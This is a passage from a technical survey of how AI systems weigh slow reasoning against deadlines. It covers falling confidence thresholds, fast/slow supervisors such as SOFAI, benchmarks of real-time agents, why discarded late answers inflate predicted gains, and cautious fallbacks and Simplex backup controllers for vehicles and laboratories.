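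The component is trained to match the answer that the full reasoning reaches, so it can learn to stop at a wrong answer if more reasoning wouldn't change it. This is sensible, since the extra time would gain nothing. But every disagreement with the full reasoning counts equally in training, regardless of the stakes.

### Thresholds that fall as a deadline nears

In the three-route example, the confidence needed to act fell as the penalty for delay rose. It can also fall during a single decision. *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines* (Frazier and Yu, 2007) studies an observer who must decide which of two sources produced a stream of noisy evidence. The penalty is 1 for an error, *c* for each unit of time, and *d* for missing the deadline. The observer knows how likely the deadline is to arrive at each moment but not when it will arrive.

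Frazier and Yu prove that the observer should keep watching while the probability is inside a certain range and answer as soon as it leaves. The range never widens over time. If the deadline is sure to arrive eventually, the range shrinks to nothing, and the observer should then give the more likely answer even if it is barely better than a guess. Later observations are as informative as earlier ones, but waiting for them carries a greater risk of missing the deadline.

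They also simulated an observer watching a series of coin-like outcomes, where the chance of one result was either 45% or 55%. Greater uncertainty about the deadline made the thresholds fall earlier, because the danger of missing it began earlier. A higher cost of time also lowered the thresholds, although the paper's discussion mistakenly states the opposite. Increasing the penalty for missing the deadline, *d*, made the thresholds fall earlier too, but the shift grew only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of *d*.

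The proof requires the penalty for a missed deadline to be at least half the penalty for an error, which may not be true of a system with a good fallback. If the fallback starts automatically at the deadline and carries a penalty of 12, compared with 100 for an error, *d* is only 0.12. Frazier and Yu note that the range of confidence levels at which the system should keep thinking may then widen with time, since missing the deadline can be better than guessing. The system in the three-route example should therefore never act on an answer with less than 88% confidence, however little time is left.

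The proof also assumes that the deadline never becomes less imminent as time passes. This assumption fails if, for example, another driver will either pull out within two seconds or wait at least a minute. If the driver hasn't pulled out after two seconds, the immediate danger is over and the car's confidence threshold can rise again.

A further assumption is that the deadline doesn't depend on the right answer. In driving it often does, because an object approaching quickly is more dangerous and leaves less time to respond. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) analyses a related problem, in which an observer must decide whether a reward is good before a deadline that depends on its value. If good rewards tend to disappear sooner, the fact that one is still available is evidence that it is bad.

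These results partly justify the behavior of the people in Ackerman and Thompson's review who accepted less confident answers the longer they worked. Lowering the standard makes sense when time is running out and a guess is better than no answer, but much less sense when there is plenty of time or a fallback with little downside.

Evidence that road users behave this way is mixed. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of models of human decisions in traffic, cites one study of pedestrians crossing a road and one of drivers turning left in which falling thresholds explained behaviour better than fixed ones. Two other studies found a U-shaped pattern, in which people needed the least evidence when the time until a vehicle arrived was moderate. A designer should calculate the threshold from the losses and the deadline instead of copying human drivers.

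### How SOFAI's supervisor chooses

SOFAI, the architecture in which a supervising component chooses between a fast and a slow solver, uses a simpler comparison. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, describe the procedure for the task of crossing a grid with hidden rules. The agent loses 50 points for each broken rule and 4 for each move, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The fast solver proposes each move, and the supervisor then takes these steps:

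1. It sets its trust in the fast solver to the solver's confidence or the share of its past moves that broke no rule, whichever is lower.
2. It accepts the move if trust is above a risk-aversion setting and the score so far is not clearly worse than usual for that position.
3. Otherwise, it divides the slow solver's expected running time by the time remaining. If the result is above 1, the slow solver probably can't finish, so the supervisor accepts the fast move.
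4. If there is enough time, it occasionally picks a solver at random to gain experience. It does this less often when risk aversion is high.
5. In all other cases, it runs the slow solver if the expected improvement in score is at least as large as the fraction from step 3, after a correction based on past performance.

To make the correction, the supervisor periodically re-solves some old problems using only the slow solver. If the new solutions are better, it becomes more likely to use the slow solver.

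The comparison in the last step resembles the expected value of computation, but the benefit and the cost have different units. The cost is a fraction of the remaining time and is at most 1 at that stage, whereas avoiding one broken rule saves 50 points. Unless designers rescale the score, almost any worthwhile improvement exceeds the cost. The supervisor therefore mainly checks whether the slow solver has time to finish, based on the solver's average running time, not its slowest runs.

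*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version that divided the expected gain by the cost. In the reported tests, the required ratio was zero, so any positive expected gain was enough to use the slow solver if it had time to run. A system for urgent decisions would need to express delay and errors in the same units.

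#### Tests with better and worse fast solvers

The grid results described earlier came from a fast solver that made no random moves, shown in the last row below. The 2025 tests also included fast solvers that made random moves. The slow solver's penalty was 208 throughout, and it took 236 milliseconds per run.

| Random moves by the fast solver | Penalty, fast solver alone | Penalty, SOFAI | Time, SOFAI |
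|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,245 | 213 | 207 ms |
| 50% | 721 | 146 | 110 ms |
| 25% | 453 | 122 | 70 ms |
| 0% | 622 | 156 | 100 ms |

When the fast solver was useless, the supervisor still worked well by using mostly the slow one, though it then saved little time. Some randomness improved the fast solver, probably because it helped the agent escape loops.

When another test raised the risk-aversion setting from its lowest value to its highest, the share of moves made by the slow solver rose from 22% to 34%, and the average number of broken rules fell from 1.75 to 0.94. The results varied a lot between runs, but a designer would want changes in this direction when mistakes are more harmful.

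Further tests in the same paper are less favourable to SOFAI. On another set of grids with the same number of forbidden moves, the slow solver alone had an average penalty of 158, while the best version of SOFAI had 196. SOFAI was still faster. When its fast solver made no random moves, SOFAI also broke only 0.24–0.40 rules per run, compared with 2.62 for the slow solver alone. Its penalty was higher because its routes were about four times as long. Which system is better therefore depends on whether a broken rule is a minor inconvenience or a collision, and the supervisor can choose well only if the scoring reflects this.

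Replaying old problems as a correction increased the running time in every comparison and sometimes increased the penalty too. These detailed results don't fully support Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' conclusion that replaying consistently improved performance.

In the 2022 tests, SOFAI used the slow solver for most moves at first, then relied more on the fast one after about 450 runs, because the fast solver could learn from the slow solver's moves. As the fast answers improve, slow reasoning adds less, so an estimate of its benefit made in a system's first month may lead to unnecessary delays a year later.

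#### Checking the answer instead of estimating confidence

For some tasks, the supervisor can check whether a fast answer is correct. *A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) describes a version of SOFAI that assigns colours to points so that no two connected points share a colour. A valid colouring is hard to find but easy to check. If the answer fails, the supervisor sends the fast model feedback on the errors and runs it again before calling the slow solver.

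*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with a fast language model and a reasoning model. Together, the models solved 42% of colouring problems with 25 points, compared with 2% for the reasoning model alone. They also fixed 70% of faulty Python programs and 73% of faulty C++ programs, while the reasoning model alone fixed 37% and 40%.

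The code comparison gives the combination an advantage, because its feedback included a failed test and the expected result. A fairer baseline would give the reasoning model the same feedback and several attempts. Even so, the results suggest that a reliable check, when available, can be more useful than a confidence score. The best colouring setup took an average of 27 seconds per problem, which might suit a laboratory schedule but not a car facing an unclear object. The car also has no quick way to check whether its answer is correct.

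## What slow reasoning delivers before a deadline

The comparison of the three routes treated slow reasoning as a single run with a known length and accuracy. Real runs vary in length, and the situation changes while they continue. Slow reasoning may therefore be much less useful before a deadline than its accuracy without one suggests. How useful it is depends on how the system handles unfinished reasoning and on which answers arrive late.

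### Three ways to reason while events continue

| Method | While time remains | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | One process reasons | The system cuts the reasoning off and asks for an answer |
| Provisional answers | One process reasons, and the system reads its current answer at intervals | The system uses the latest answer |
| Parallel processes | A slow process plans while a quick one chooses each action | The quick process uses whatever part of the plan exists |

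#### Stopping at a limit

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents under time limits in three simple games. The agent crosses a road full of moving cars, steers a snake towards food that soon disappears, or cooks with a partner who follows a script. Each game advances at a fixed rate, measured in tokens. If the agent has no valid action ready, by default it keeps going in the same direction or stands idle.

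DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it was cut off at its token limit. DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning, scored 0.39. R1 mostly acted usefully only when its reasoning fit within the limit, since otherwise the cutoff usually left the agent with no action.

#### Reading provisional answers

Stopping reasoning early does less damage if the system can always get a valid answer from the unfinished reasoning. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) does this for questions with a fixed list of options. At chosen points, the system copies the model's working state, adds a sentence telling the copy to stop thinking, and reads the probability the copy gives to each option's letter. The original continues reasoning from where it was.

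The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B on 8,359 test questions. The times assume a speed of 64 tokens per second, for illustration.

| Reasoning so far | Accuracy | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 0 s |
| 256 tokens | 62.7% | 4 s |
| 512 tokens | 68.9% | 8 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 77.4% | 16 s |
| 2,048 tokens | 81.4% | 32 s |
| All of it (at most 4,096 tokens) | 82.7% | Up to 64 s |

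The first 256 tokens add less than one percentage point. A car with 3.2 seconds would gain almost nothing from this reasoner, whereas a laboratory with 16 seconds would get about three quarters of the full improvement. A stopping rule based on only the next few seconds would end the reasoning before the improvement began.

Each provisional answer comes with a confidence score, but the raw scores rise faster than accuracy as the reasoning gets longer. Ding and colleagues therefore fitted a separate correction for each reading point, which kept the calibration error between 0.017 and 0.036. A system that runs out of time can act on the latest answer if its corrected confidence is high enough (above 88% in the three-route example) and otherwise take the fallback.

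The readings can also save time when there is no deadline. ThinkJev accepts the fast answer if confidence in it is high enough, and otherwise stops reasoning at the first reading that reaches the same level. It answered 35.5% of questions without reasoning and stopped early on another 25.5%. Compared with always reasoning to the end, it used 72% as many tokens, and its accuracy was 81.6% instead of 82.7%. The token figure excludes the short computations that produce the readings, and the tests used token limits instead of live deadlines.

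In the same tests, a rule based on the fast answer's confidence sent nearly all date comparisons and chess puzzles to slow reasoning. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 99.0% on the date comparisons, but only from 40.4% to 45.8% on the chess puzzles. With a deadline near, slow reasoning on the chess puzzles would have used up the time for little gain in accuracy.

#### Running a quick and a slow process together

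Wen and colleagues also built AgileThinker, which runs two language models at once.

1. The slow model reasons about a snapshot of the game and writes out its thinking as it goes.
2. The game continues. Towards the end of each step, the quick model receives the latest state and the slow model's unfinished reasoning.
3. The quick model chooses an action before the step ends.
4. The slow model keeps reasoning in the background until it finishes its plan.

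This arrangement addresses a problem that also affected the live Doom games, where plans relied on frames that were many seconds old. The slow model's snapshot still goes out of date, but the quick model can adjust the plan to the current state. In one example, the slow model worked out that taking the nearest food would trap the snake, and the quick model used that warning to choose a safer direction.

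With 32,000 tokens per game step, the slow model alone scored 0.92 and AgileThinker 0.90. With only 4,000 tokens, the slow model's score fell to 0.05 and AgileThinker's to 0.58. The quick model alone kept up with the game at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

These games are much slower than driving. In a test on a real clock, each step lasted six minutes. The quick model did best when allowed about 2,000–5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 1.5 to 4 minutes to generate at the measured speed. The results support running both processes at once, but they don't show that two language models could control a car.

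A faster test gave less favourable results. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built a version of AgileThinker from a small model in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* and gave it 50–400 tokens per step. On unfamiliar tasks, it earned an average of 18% of the available reward, the same as the slow reasoner alone.

A system that uses parallel processing still needs a fallback, because the quick process can also fail to answer in time. The default in the snake game is to keep going straight, which would be a poor choice for a car approaching an unclear object.

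### Paused, real-time and token clocks

Most tests of language-model agents pause the environment while the model thinks. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this pause raises the models' scores. It has 50 tasks, 30 on simulated websites and 20 in games. One task is to win a live auction without exceeding a price limit. The agent receives up to one screenshot per second and replies with an action such as a click, a keystroke or a wait. If it takes longer than a second to reply, it misses the screenshots in between.

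The researchers ran the tasks on three clocks. The paused clock stops while the model works. The real-time clock keeps running for as long as the response takes, including delays on the server. The token clock moves the simulated world forward by a fixed amount for each token the model writes. If the model writes *n* tokens before it acts, the delay is

Δ*t* = *n*/κ,

where κ is the number of tokens per simulated second. The main tests used κ = 64, so a model that writes 320 tokens acts 5 seconds late, however fast its server is. The token clock ignores network delays and the time needed to process the screenshot. It therefore shows the effect of deliberation separately from the effect of server speed.

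| Model | Effort | Paused | Token clock | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 70% | 34% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 60% | 54% | 28% |

At high effort, both models completed 70% of the tasks when the simulation paused while they reasoned, but only 14% and 24% in real time. Slow servers can't explain the whole loss, because the models also fell to 30% and 34% on the token clock, which advances simulated time by the number of tokens generated. The size of that fall depends on how many tokens are allowed per simulated second. At low effort, raising the allowance from 64 to 128 increased Opus's completion rate from 44% to 56%.

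More effort helped both models on the paused clock and hurt them on the real-time and token clocks. The real-time differences are only two tasks out of 50, so they are weak evidence on their own, but the token-clock differences are larger. But Kimi K3 did better with more effort on the token clock, rising from 24% at low effort to 36% at high effort. A designer therefore has to test both settings to find out which is better under pressure.

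GPT-6 Astra had the best real-time result of the 12 models, at 44%. At high effort, it completed 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. The lower figure is more relevant to high-risk decisions, which often allow only one attempt. OpenAI's decision model, which picks from a list of options instead of writing text, was fast, at about 1.1 seconds per decision, but completed only 8–12% of the tasks.

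Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra assign one main cause to each of 2,326 of the failures. It attributed 19% to reasoning for too long, 13% to acting when the agent should have waited or the reverse, and 9% to missing a change on the screen. In a board game with a limit of ten seconds per move, Gemini mentioned the limit in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates for 12.5 seconds and ran out of time.

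People responded better than the agents to rapid movement but were slower to interpret detailed rules. The 27 participants, who typically acted every 0.87 seconds, succeeded in 72% of attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. On the web tasks, they succeeded in only 7.3% of attempts, compared with 52.2% for the best agent.

### When the most valuable answers arrive late

Realtime-Bench measures how many tasks agents complete, but not whether the answers that miss a deadline differ from those that meet it. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) studied this with simulated laboratory samples. A language model receives noisy measurements of an optical fibre or a batch of tiny semiconductor particles and decides whether to accept or reject the sample. If its answer is late or invalid, the system rejects the sample by default.

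Accepting a good sample gains 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting gains nothing. Removing the sample also carries a tiny penalty. Accepting is worth 2*p* − 1 points on average, where *p* is the probability that the sample is good. The researchers designed the simulation so that they could calculate *p* exactly. An answer's *decision regret* is the value of the best action minus the value of the action the model chose.

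#### Thinking without a deadline

Claude Haiku 5.5 answers directly in fast mode and can reason first in thinking mode. On 1,200 decisions with no deadline for the answer, thinking mode cut average regret from fast mode's 0.268 to 0.057, a reduction of 79%.

Much of this gain came from avoiding requests for laboratory work that there was no time to do. In this first test, the model could also request further measurement or adjustment of the sample, although neither could be finished before the process had to end. Fast mode often did this when it should have accepted, which accounted for 0.189 of its regret. Thinking reduced that part to 0.043. Higher effort settings brought no detectable further gain, but the highest raised the 99th-percentile response time from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

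#### The effect of a deadline

The next test covered 600 new decisions, and the only options were to accept or reject. With 60 seconds to answer, thinking mode earned 0.123 more per decision than fast mode. With 2.1 seconds, its advantage was only 0.005. Nearly all fast answers arrived within 2.1 seconds, but only 54.5% of the thinking answers did.

That clock started when the request was sent to the model, but in a real process the wait begins as soon as the measurement is available. When timed from that point, preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, and at least 96.5% of answers in both modes missed the 2.1-second deadline. This delay should count as part of the overhead that a system subtracts when calculating the time available.

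These tests collected a new answer for each deadline, so the answers might have differed between deadlines. The researchers therefore took 1,200 further decisions, recorded one answer per mode for each with 60 seconds allowed, and then worked out which answers would have met a 2.1-second deadline. Gains in the table are averages, measured relative to rejecting the sample.

| | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
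|---|---|---|
| Answers on time | 96% | 45% |
| Gain, all answers | 0.050 | 0.161 |
| Gain, on-time answers | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| Gain, late answers | 0.044 | 0.251 |
| On-time share × gain of all answers | 0.048 | 0.073 |
| Gain actually delivered | 0.048 | 0.023 |

Thinking-mode answers that missed the deadline were worth about 0.25 on average, while those that met it were worth about 0.05. Of the on-time answers, 96% used no thinking tokens, so they were much like fast answers. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained an average of 0.53, but none of them arrived in time.

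The fallback helps explain this pattern. Because it already rejects the sample, the model can improve on it only by correctly accepting, and the model apparently reasoned longest on cases where it was most likely to do so. The study doesn't establish whether longer reasoning improved those answers or whether the model reasoned longer about cases with more to gain.

#### Why multiplying the averages gives the wrong result

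A designer might predict the gain from slow reasoning by measuring how often answers arrive on time and the average gain from an answer, then multiplying the two. If the average gain is 0.2 and half the answers arrive on time, the predicted gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Now suppose the on-time answers gain 0.05 each and the late ones 0.35. The average is still 0.2, but the system uses only the on-time half, so it gains 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. The prediction of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 is four times too high because the average includes the late answers' larger gains.

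To find the error in general, let *t* be the share of answers that arrive on time, and let *v*ₒₙ and *v*ₗₐₜₑ be the average gains of on-time and late answers. All answers are valid here. The average gain is *tv*ₒₙ + (1 − *t*)*v*ₗₐₜₑ, and multiplying it by *t* gives the prediction. The gain actually delivered is *tv*ₒₙ. Subtracting it from the prediction leaves

*t*(1 − *t*)(*v*ₗₐₜₑ − *v*ₒₙ).

In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.075, the difference between 0.1 and 0.025. The error is zero if every answer is on time, every answer is late, or late and on-time answers are worth the same. For a given difference in value, it is largest when half the answers arrive on time. If late answers are worth less than on-time ones, the error is negative and the prediction is too low.

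For Haiku's thinking mode, the simple product predicts a gain of 0.073, more than fast mode's 0.048. The actual gain was 0.023, less than half of fast mode's. A laboratory that relied on the product would have chosen the wrong mode for this deadline.

Some of the error came from mixing different kinds of case. When Barazandeh and colleagues made the prediction separately for groups of similar cases and averaged the results, it fell to 0.047, still about twice the gain delivered. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, the product again overstated the advantage of thinking, but thinking did slightly better than fast mode, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that the product overstates the advantage of thinking is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fast mode is better at 2.1 seconds.

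The choice of fallback can reverse the direction of the error. In an unplanned check, the researchers rescored the same answers as if a late answer led to *accepting* the sample. The product then understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds. A gain measured with one fallback may not apply to a system that uses another.

#### Other models and the limits of the simulation

The researchers did not detect the same effects in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its regret was 0.062 in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking, a difference that could be due to chance. They also detected no change in thinking's advantage between 2.1 and 60 seconds. Sonnet's fast answers were already good, which may have left less room for thinking to improve them. However, the test couldn't rule out effects of a few hundredths of a point.

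In a further comparison, the best model depended on the deadline. The test used 480 decisions, split equally among easy, medium and hard. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking gained 0.454 per decision when the system used all its answers, close to the best possible 0.476. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, it gained 0.047, while Sonnet's fast mode gained 0.284. With deadlines of 4 seconds or more, a faster and more expensive version of Opus gained the most.

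The faulty prediction doesn't always lead to a bad choice. The models and modes selected by the two methods led to different net values in only four of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and those differences could be due to chance. But a designer who wants to know whether the best option is good enough still needs the correct value.

All the samples were synthetic, each case involved a single final decision, and a short exact calculation could solve the problem better than any language model. All the hosted models came from Anthropic. The study therefore doesn't show how much a real laboratory would gain or lose, but the arithmetic behind the overstatement applies to any system that discards late answers.

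### How a busy server makes answers late

Barazandeh and colleagues also measured how much a busy server delays answers. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a single graphics processor, sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once, and replaced any answer that took 45 seconds or longer with the fallback.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Average arrival of a thinking answer | 39 s | 87 s |
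| Speed of each thinking answer | 36 tokens/s | 17 tokens/s |
| Total server output | 140 tokens/s | 438 tokens/s |
| Fast answers on time | 100% | 100% |

Under the heavier load, each thinking answer came out at half the speed, although the server produced three times as many tokens per second in total. An operator who watched only total output would have thought the server was doing better. In the 45 seconds, an answer could reach only about 600 tokens instead of 1,500, and half the answers needed more than about 1,260. Of the extra 48 seconds, 40 came from slower writing and most of the rest from waiting for the first token.

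The researchers created these bursts deliberately. In an earlier trial, even 56 simulated laboratories using fast mode didn't fully load the processor when their requests arrived at ordinary times. But emergencies can create bursts too. If a power cut triggers alarms on fifty instruments, they may all send requests for careful reasoning at once, when an answer is most urgent.

Fast answers still arrived on time under the heavier load because they were only about seven tokens long. A system could request both modes at once and use the thinking answer if it arrives in time, the fast answer if it doesn't, and the fallback if neither does. On recorded Haiku answers, this rule gained 0.0077 more per decision than the better single mode at each deadline, but it cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive. Sending both requests also adds to the server's load, which the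 replay of recorded answers didn't measure.

### Score the action that runs

These results lead to a simple rule for testing. The score should come from the action that the system actually carries out, whether that is the slow answer, the fast one or the fallback. A test can apply the rule as follows:

1. Start the clock when the evidence becomes available.
2. Record each answer together with its arrival time.
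3. Replace late or invalid answers with the fallback that the finished system would use.
4. Score the resulting action by the benefit or harm it causes.
5. Repeat the test at the heaviest load the system has to handle.

*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) extends this idea to decisions that stay in effect until a newer one replaces them. In one simulated task, a call centre has to pause recording while a customer reads out card details. An answer that was right when the model received the request can be wrong by the time it takes effect, so the recording may capture the card number.

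*In-force accuracy* is the share of time for which the decision in effect is right. Suppose the right decision changes every 10 seconds and a model always gives it, but 2 seconds late. The decision in effect is then wrong for 2 seconds out of every 10, so in-force accuracy is 80%.

| Model | Accuracy without timing | In-force accuracy | Main cause of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 99.9% | 49.5% | Outdated decisions, 47.4% of the time |
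| Jev, a fast decision model | 62.4% | 58.5% | Wrong judgements, 35.1% of the time |

The scores average over situations that update every 0.5 to 8 seconds. Astra had almost perfect judgement but took more than two seconds to respond. Jev responded in 0.23 seconds but was often wrong. A faster server would help Astra but do little for Jev. When updates came every 8 seconds, Astra scored 87.5%, the highest of the six main setups.

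Lin and Wang also combined recordings from fast and slow models, so that the fast model decided first and the slow one could correct it. The best pair, Perplexity's decision model with Astra, reached 69.5%, compared with 63.4% for the fast model alone. A correction can do harm if it replaces a decision based on newer information. With updates every second, Jev alone scored 56.7%. Letting late corrections from another model overwrite its newer decisions lowered this to 49.4%, but discarding the outdated corrections kept it at 56.7%. A system that runs two processes therefore has to record which observation each answer used, as well as when the answer arrived.

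In-force accuracy counts every second equally, so a test of high-risk decisions would also need to weight errors by harm. Leaving a recorder paused for two extra seconds is less harmful than recording a card number for two seconds.

### Training with a running clock

Developers usually train reasoning models on tasks that wait for an answer, so the models have little reason to learn when to stop. Schneider and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two games that continued while it reasoned. One was Snake, and the other was Frogger, in which a frog has to cross lanes of traffic. Their method combines three techniques:

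- The model trains on games that move on whether or not it has acted, so a slow response has consequences.
- Each new state of the game enters the model's context while it is still reasoning, so it can change its mind before acting.
- Training starts with 1,600 tokens between game updates and gradually reduces the number, so the model first learns to play well and then to play quickly.

On average across the two games, the method earned 33% more reward on familiar types of task, and 55% more on unfamiliar ones, than the strongest approach without real-time training. The next table shows results for an unfamiliar Frogger task, in which the frog must cross the road and return.

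| Training | Won, 400 tokens per update | Won, 50 tokens per update | Losses at 50 tokens per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 49.2% | 0% | All from acting too late |
| Reasoning stops at a fixed limit | 97.2% | 24.2% | All from wrong moves |
| All three techniques | 94.6% | 69.3% | 19.0% too late, 11.7% wrong moves |

The fixed limit worked slightly better when there was plenty of time. Under more pressure, the limit prevented late moves but made the model act before it had found a safe move. The model trained with all three techniques could take longer over a difficult move when waiting was safe, and it lost far fewer games overall.

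On familiar Snake tasks with 100 tokens per update, ordinary training produced a score of 0.03. Training on continuing games raised the score to 0.54, adding new states during reasoning raised it to 0.57, and gradually increasing the pressure raised it to 0.90.

The evidence comes from one small model in two grid games, with time measured in tokens. The training also requires slowing the world down at first, which developers can do in a driving simulator but not on a road. At the highest pressure, the trained model still acted too late in 19% of the Frogger games, so a driving system that used such a model would still need an outside timer.

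## Cautious fallback actions when there is no time

A timer can start the fallback when reasoning takes too long, but this helps only if the fallback is a good action. Designers have to choose it in advance, without knowing exactly what will trigger it.

### What a fallback must satisfy

A fallback action has to be quick, because it starts when time has almost run out. It should need little information, because the system uses it when the situation is unclear. It must also be tolerable under every plausible interpretation of the situation. Preferably, it still allows the system or a person to make a better decision later.

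| Requirement | An action that meets it | An action that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | Braking | Draining a reactor that will overheat before it is empty |
| Needs little information | Slowing down in the same lane | Changing lanes, which requires knowing who is alongside |
| Tolerable under every plausible reading | Holding a doubtful drug order for a stable patient | Giving fluid to a patient who may have heart failure |
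| Keeps options open | Quarantining a suspicious file | Deleting the file |

A fallback is rarely the best action for any one interpretation of a situation. Suppose an object in the road is either a plastic bag or a child. The best action is to drive on if it's a bag and brake as hard as possible if it's a child. Moderate braking, the fallback, is slightly worse than driving on if it's a bag, but far better if it's a child.

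The requirements can conflict. Hard braking is quick and needs little information, but it may not be tolerable if a lorry is close behind. Designers therefore have to test a fallback in the unusual situations that are likely to trigger it, as well as in ordinary traffic.

### Choosing an action that is safe for every likely class

In Salay and Czarnecki's driving design, the system passes several possible classes to the driving policy, instead of one, to find a tolerable action. These classes form the *credible set*, the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a required level, α. The system builds it by adding classes from most to least probable until the total reaches α.

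In one example, an image shows a person walking beside a bicycle. The classifier gives cyclist a probability of 0.55, pedestrian 0.40 and car 0.05. Choosing the most likely class would give the wrong answer, cyclist. With α = 0.95, the car must consider enough classes to reach a total probability of 0.95, so it considers both cyclist and pedestrian. It then chooses an action that is safe for both, such as slowing down and leaving enough room for someone who might suddenly stop or turn.

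Under certain conditions, the true class is in the set at least 95% of the time, so an action that is safe for every class in the set is safe at least 95% of the time.

The guarantee first requires the probabilities to be calibrated for every class, not only the top one. If 15% of the objects with these scores turned out to be cars, the set would contain the true class only 85% of the time. Designers can check this on labelled images by counting how often the set contains the true class, with separate counts for conditions such as night and rain. The true class must also be on the classifier's list, so the guarantee doesn't cover wholly unfamiliar objects.

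The second condition is that some action is safe for every class in the set. This condition fails for the cardiac patient in the Protos example, because the treatment for either suspected cause could kill a patient with the other, and giving no treatment is dangerous too. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that designers may be able to prove that a safe action always exists by restricting where the system operates. For example, a slow shuttle on a private road might always be able to stop. Slow reasoning would still be useful, because a more certain answer would let the shuttle drive less cautiously.

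A 95% guarantee is weak for driving because it allows one unsafe action in 20 uses. In the example, raising α to 0.96 would add "car" to the set, and the action would then have to be safe for all three classes. Stronger guarantees therefore tend to require more cautious actions.

The credible set also doesn't account for how much harm each mistake would do. If the probabilities were 0.96 for cyclist and 0.04 for pedestrian, the 95% set would contain only cyclist. But if passing at normal speed caused no loss for a cyclist and a loss of 100 for a pedestrian, its expected loss would be 4. Slowing down would be better if it caused a loss of only 1. A system should therefore allow for an unlikely class whenever the expected loss from ignoring it is greater than the loss from the extra caution.

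### Backup controllers

A safe action is useful only while the system can still carry it out. Control engineers address this with the *Simplex architecture*, which *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design itself to about 1997. It has three parts:

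- The main controller performs well, but nobody has proved that it is safe. It might be a neural network.
- The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it keeps the system safe from certain starting states.
- The decision module monitors the system and switches to the backup when necessary.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a *recoverable state* as one from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. A state can be currently safe but not recoverable. The braking car from the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 50 metres to stop. If it is 40 metres from an obstacle, it hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the collision.

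The decision module therefore has to switch early. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of shrinking the recoverable region by the most the state could change before the next check. If the car checks every 0.1 seconds, it can travel 2 metres between checks, so it should switch at 52 metres. The 0.3 seconds of overhead in the earlier example add 6 metres, raising the switching distance to 58 metres.

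This switch depends on the car's position and speed, not on the main controller's confidence. It can therefore prevent harm from a missed escalation, because a car heading for a wall would brake at 58 metres even if the controller were 99% confident that the road was clear. But the decision module needs data that shows the wall, and if it relies on the same faulty camera data as the main controller, both will miss it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original design protects only against faults in the main controller, and only if the backup and the decision module work correctly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach to perception.

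*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which it rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The manoeuvre is quick, and the system can perform it without identifying why the aircraft was heading for the ground.

#### Checking the backup while the system runs

It is difficult to prove in advance that a complicated backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes the general idea that the system can return at any time to the last safe path it calculated. A faulty new plan then does no harm, because the system can reject it and continue with the old one.

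In one case study by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft. The architecture provably prevented collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. Such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft, so how well real aircraft are protected depends on the model's accuracy.

#### Switching too early

A backup that takes over too often prevents the main controller from doing its job. If engineers always assumed the slippery road from the earlier example, they would calculate a stopping distance of 80 metres instead of 50, and on a dry road the backup would intervene 30 metres earlier than necessary.

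*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this by doing part of the safety analysis in advance, then using current conditions to construct the region from which the system can recover. Its tests include real-world experiments with a machine-learning controller trained to imitate examples. *Synergistic Simplex* describes Neural Simplex, in which the backup passes limited information to the main controller to reduce unnecessary switches.

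Communication delays have the opposite effect, because the backup must take over earlier. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* describes Net-Simplex, which adjusts the recoverable region for a network delay of limited length. If commands reached the braking car half a second late, it would have to begin its fallback 10 metres sooner.

### Keeping several recovery plans open

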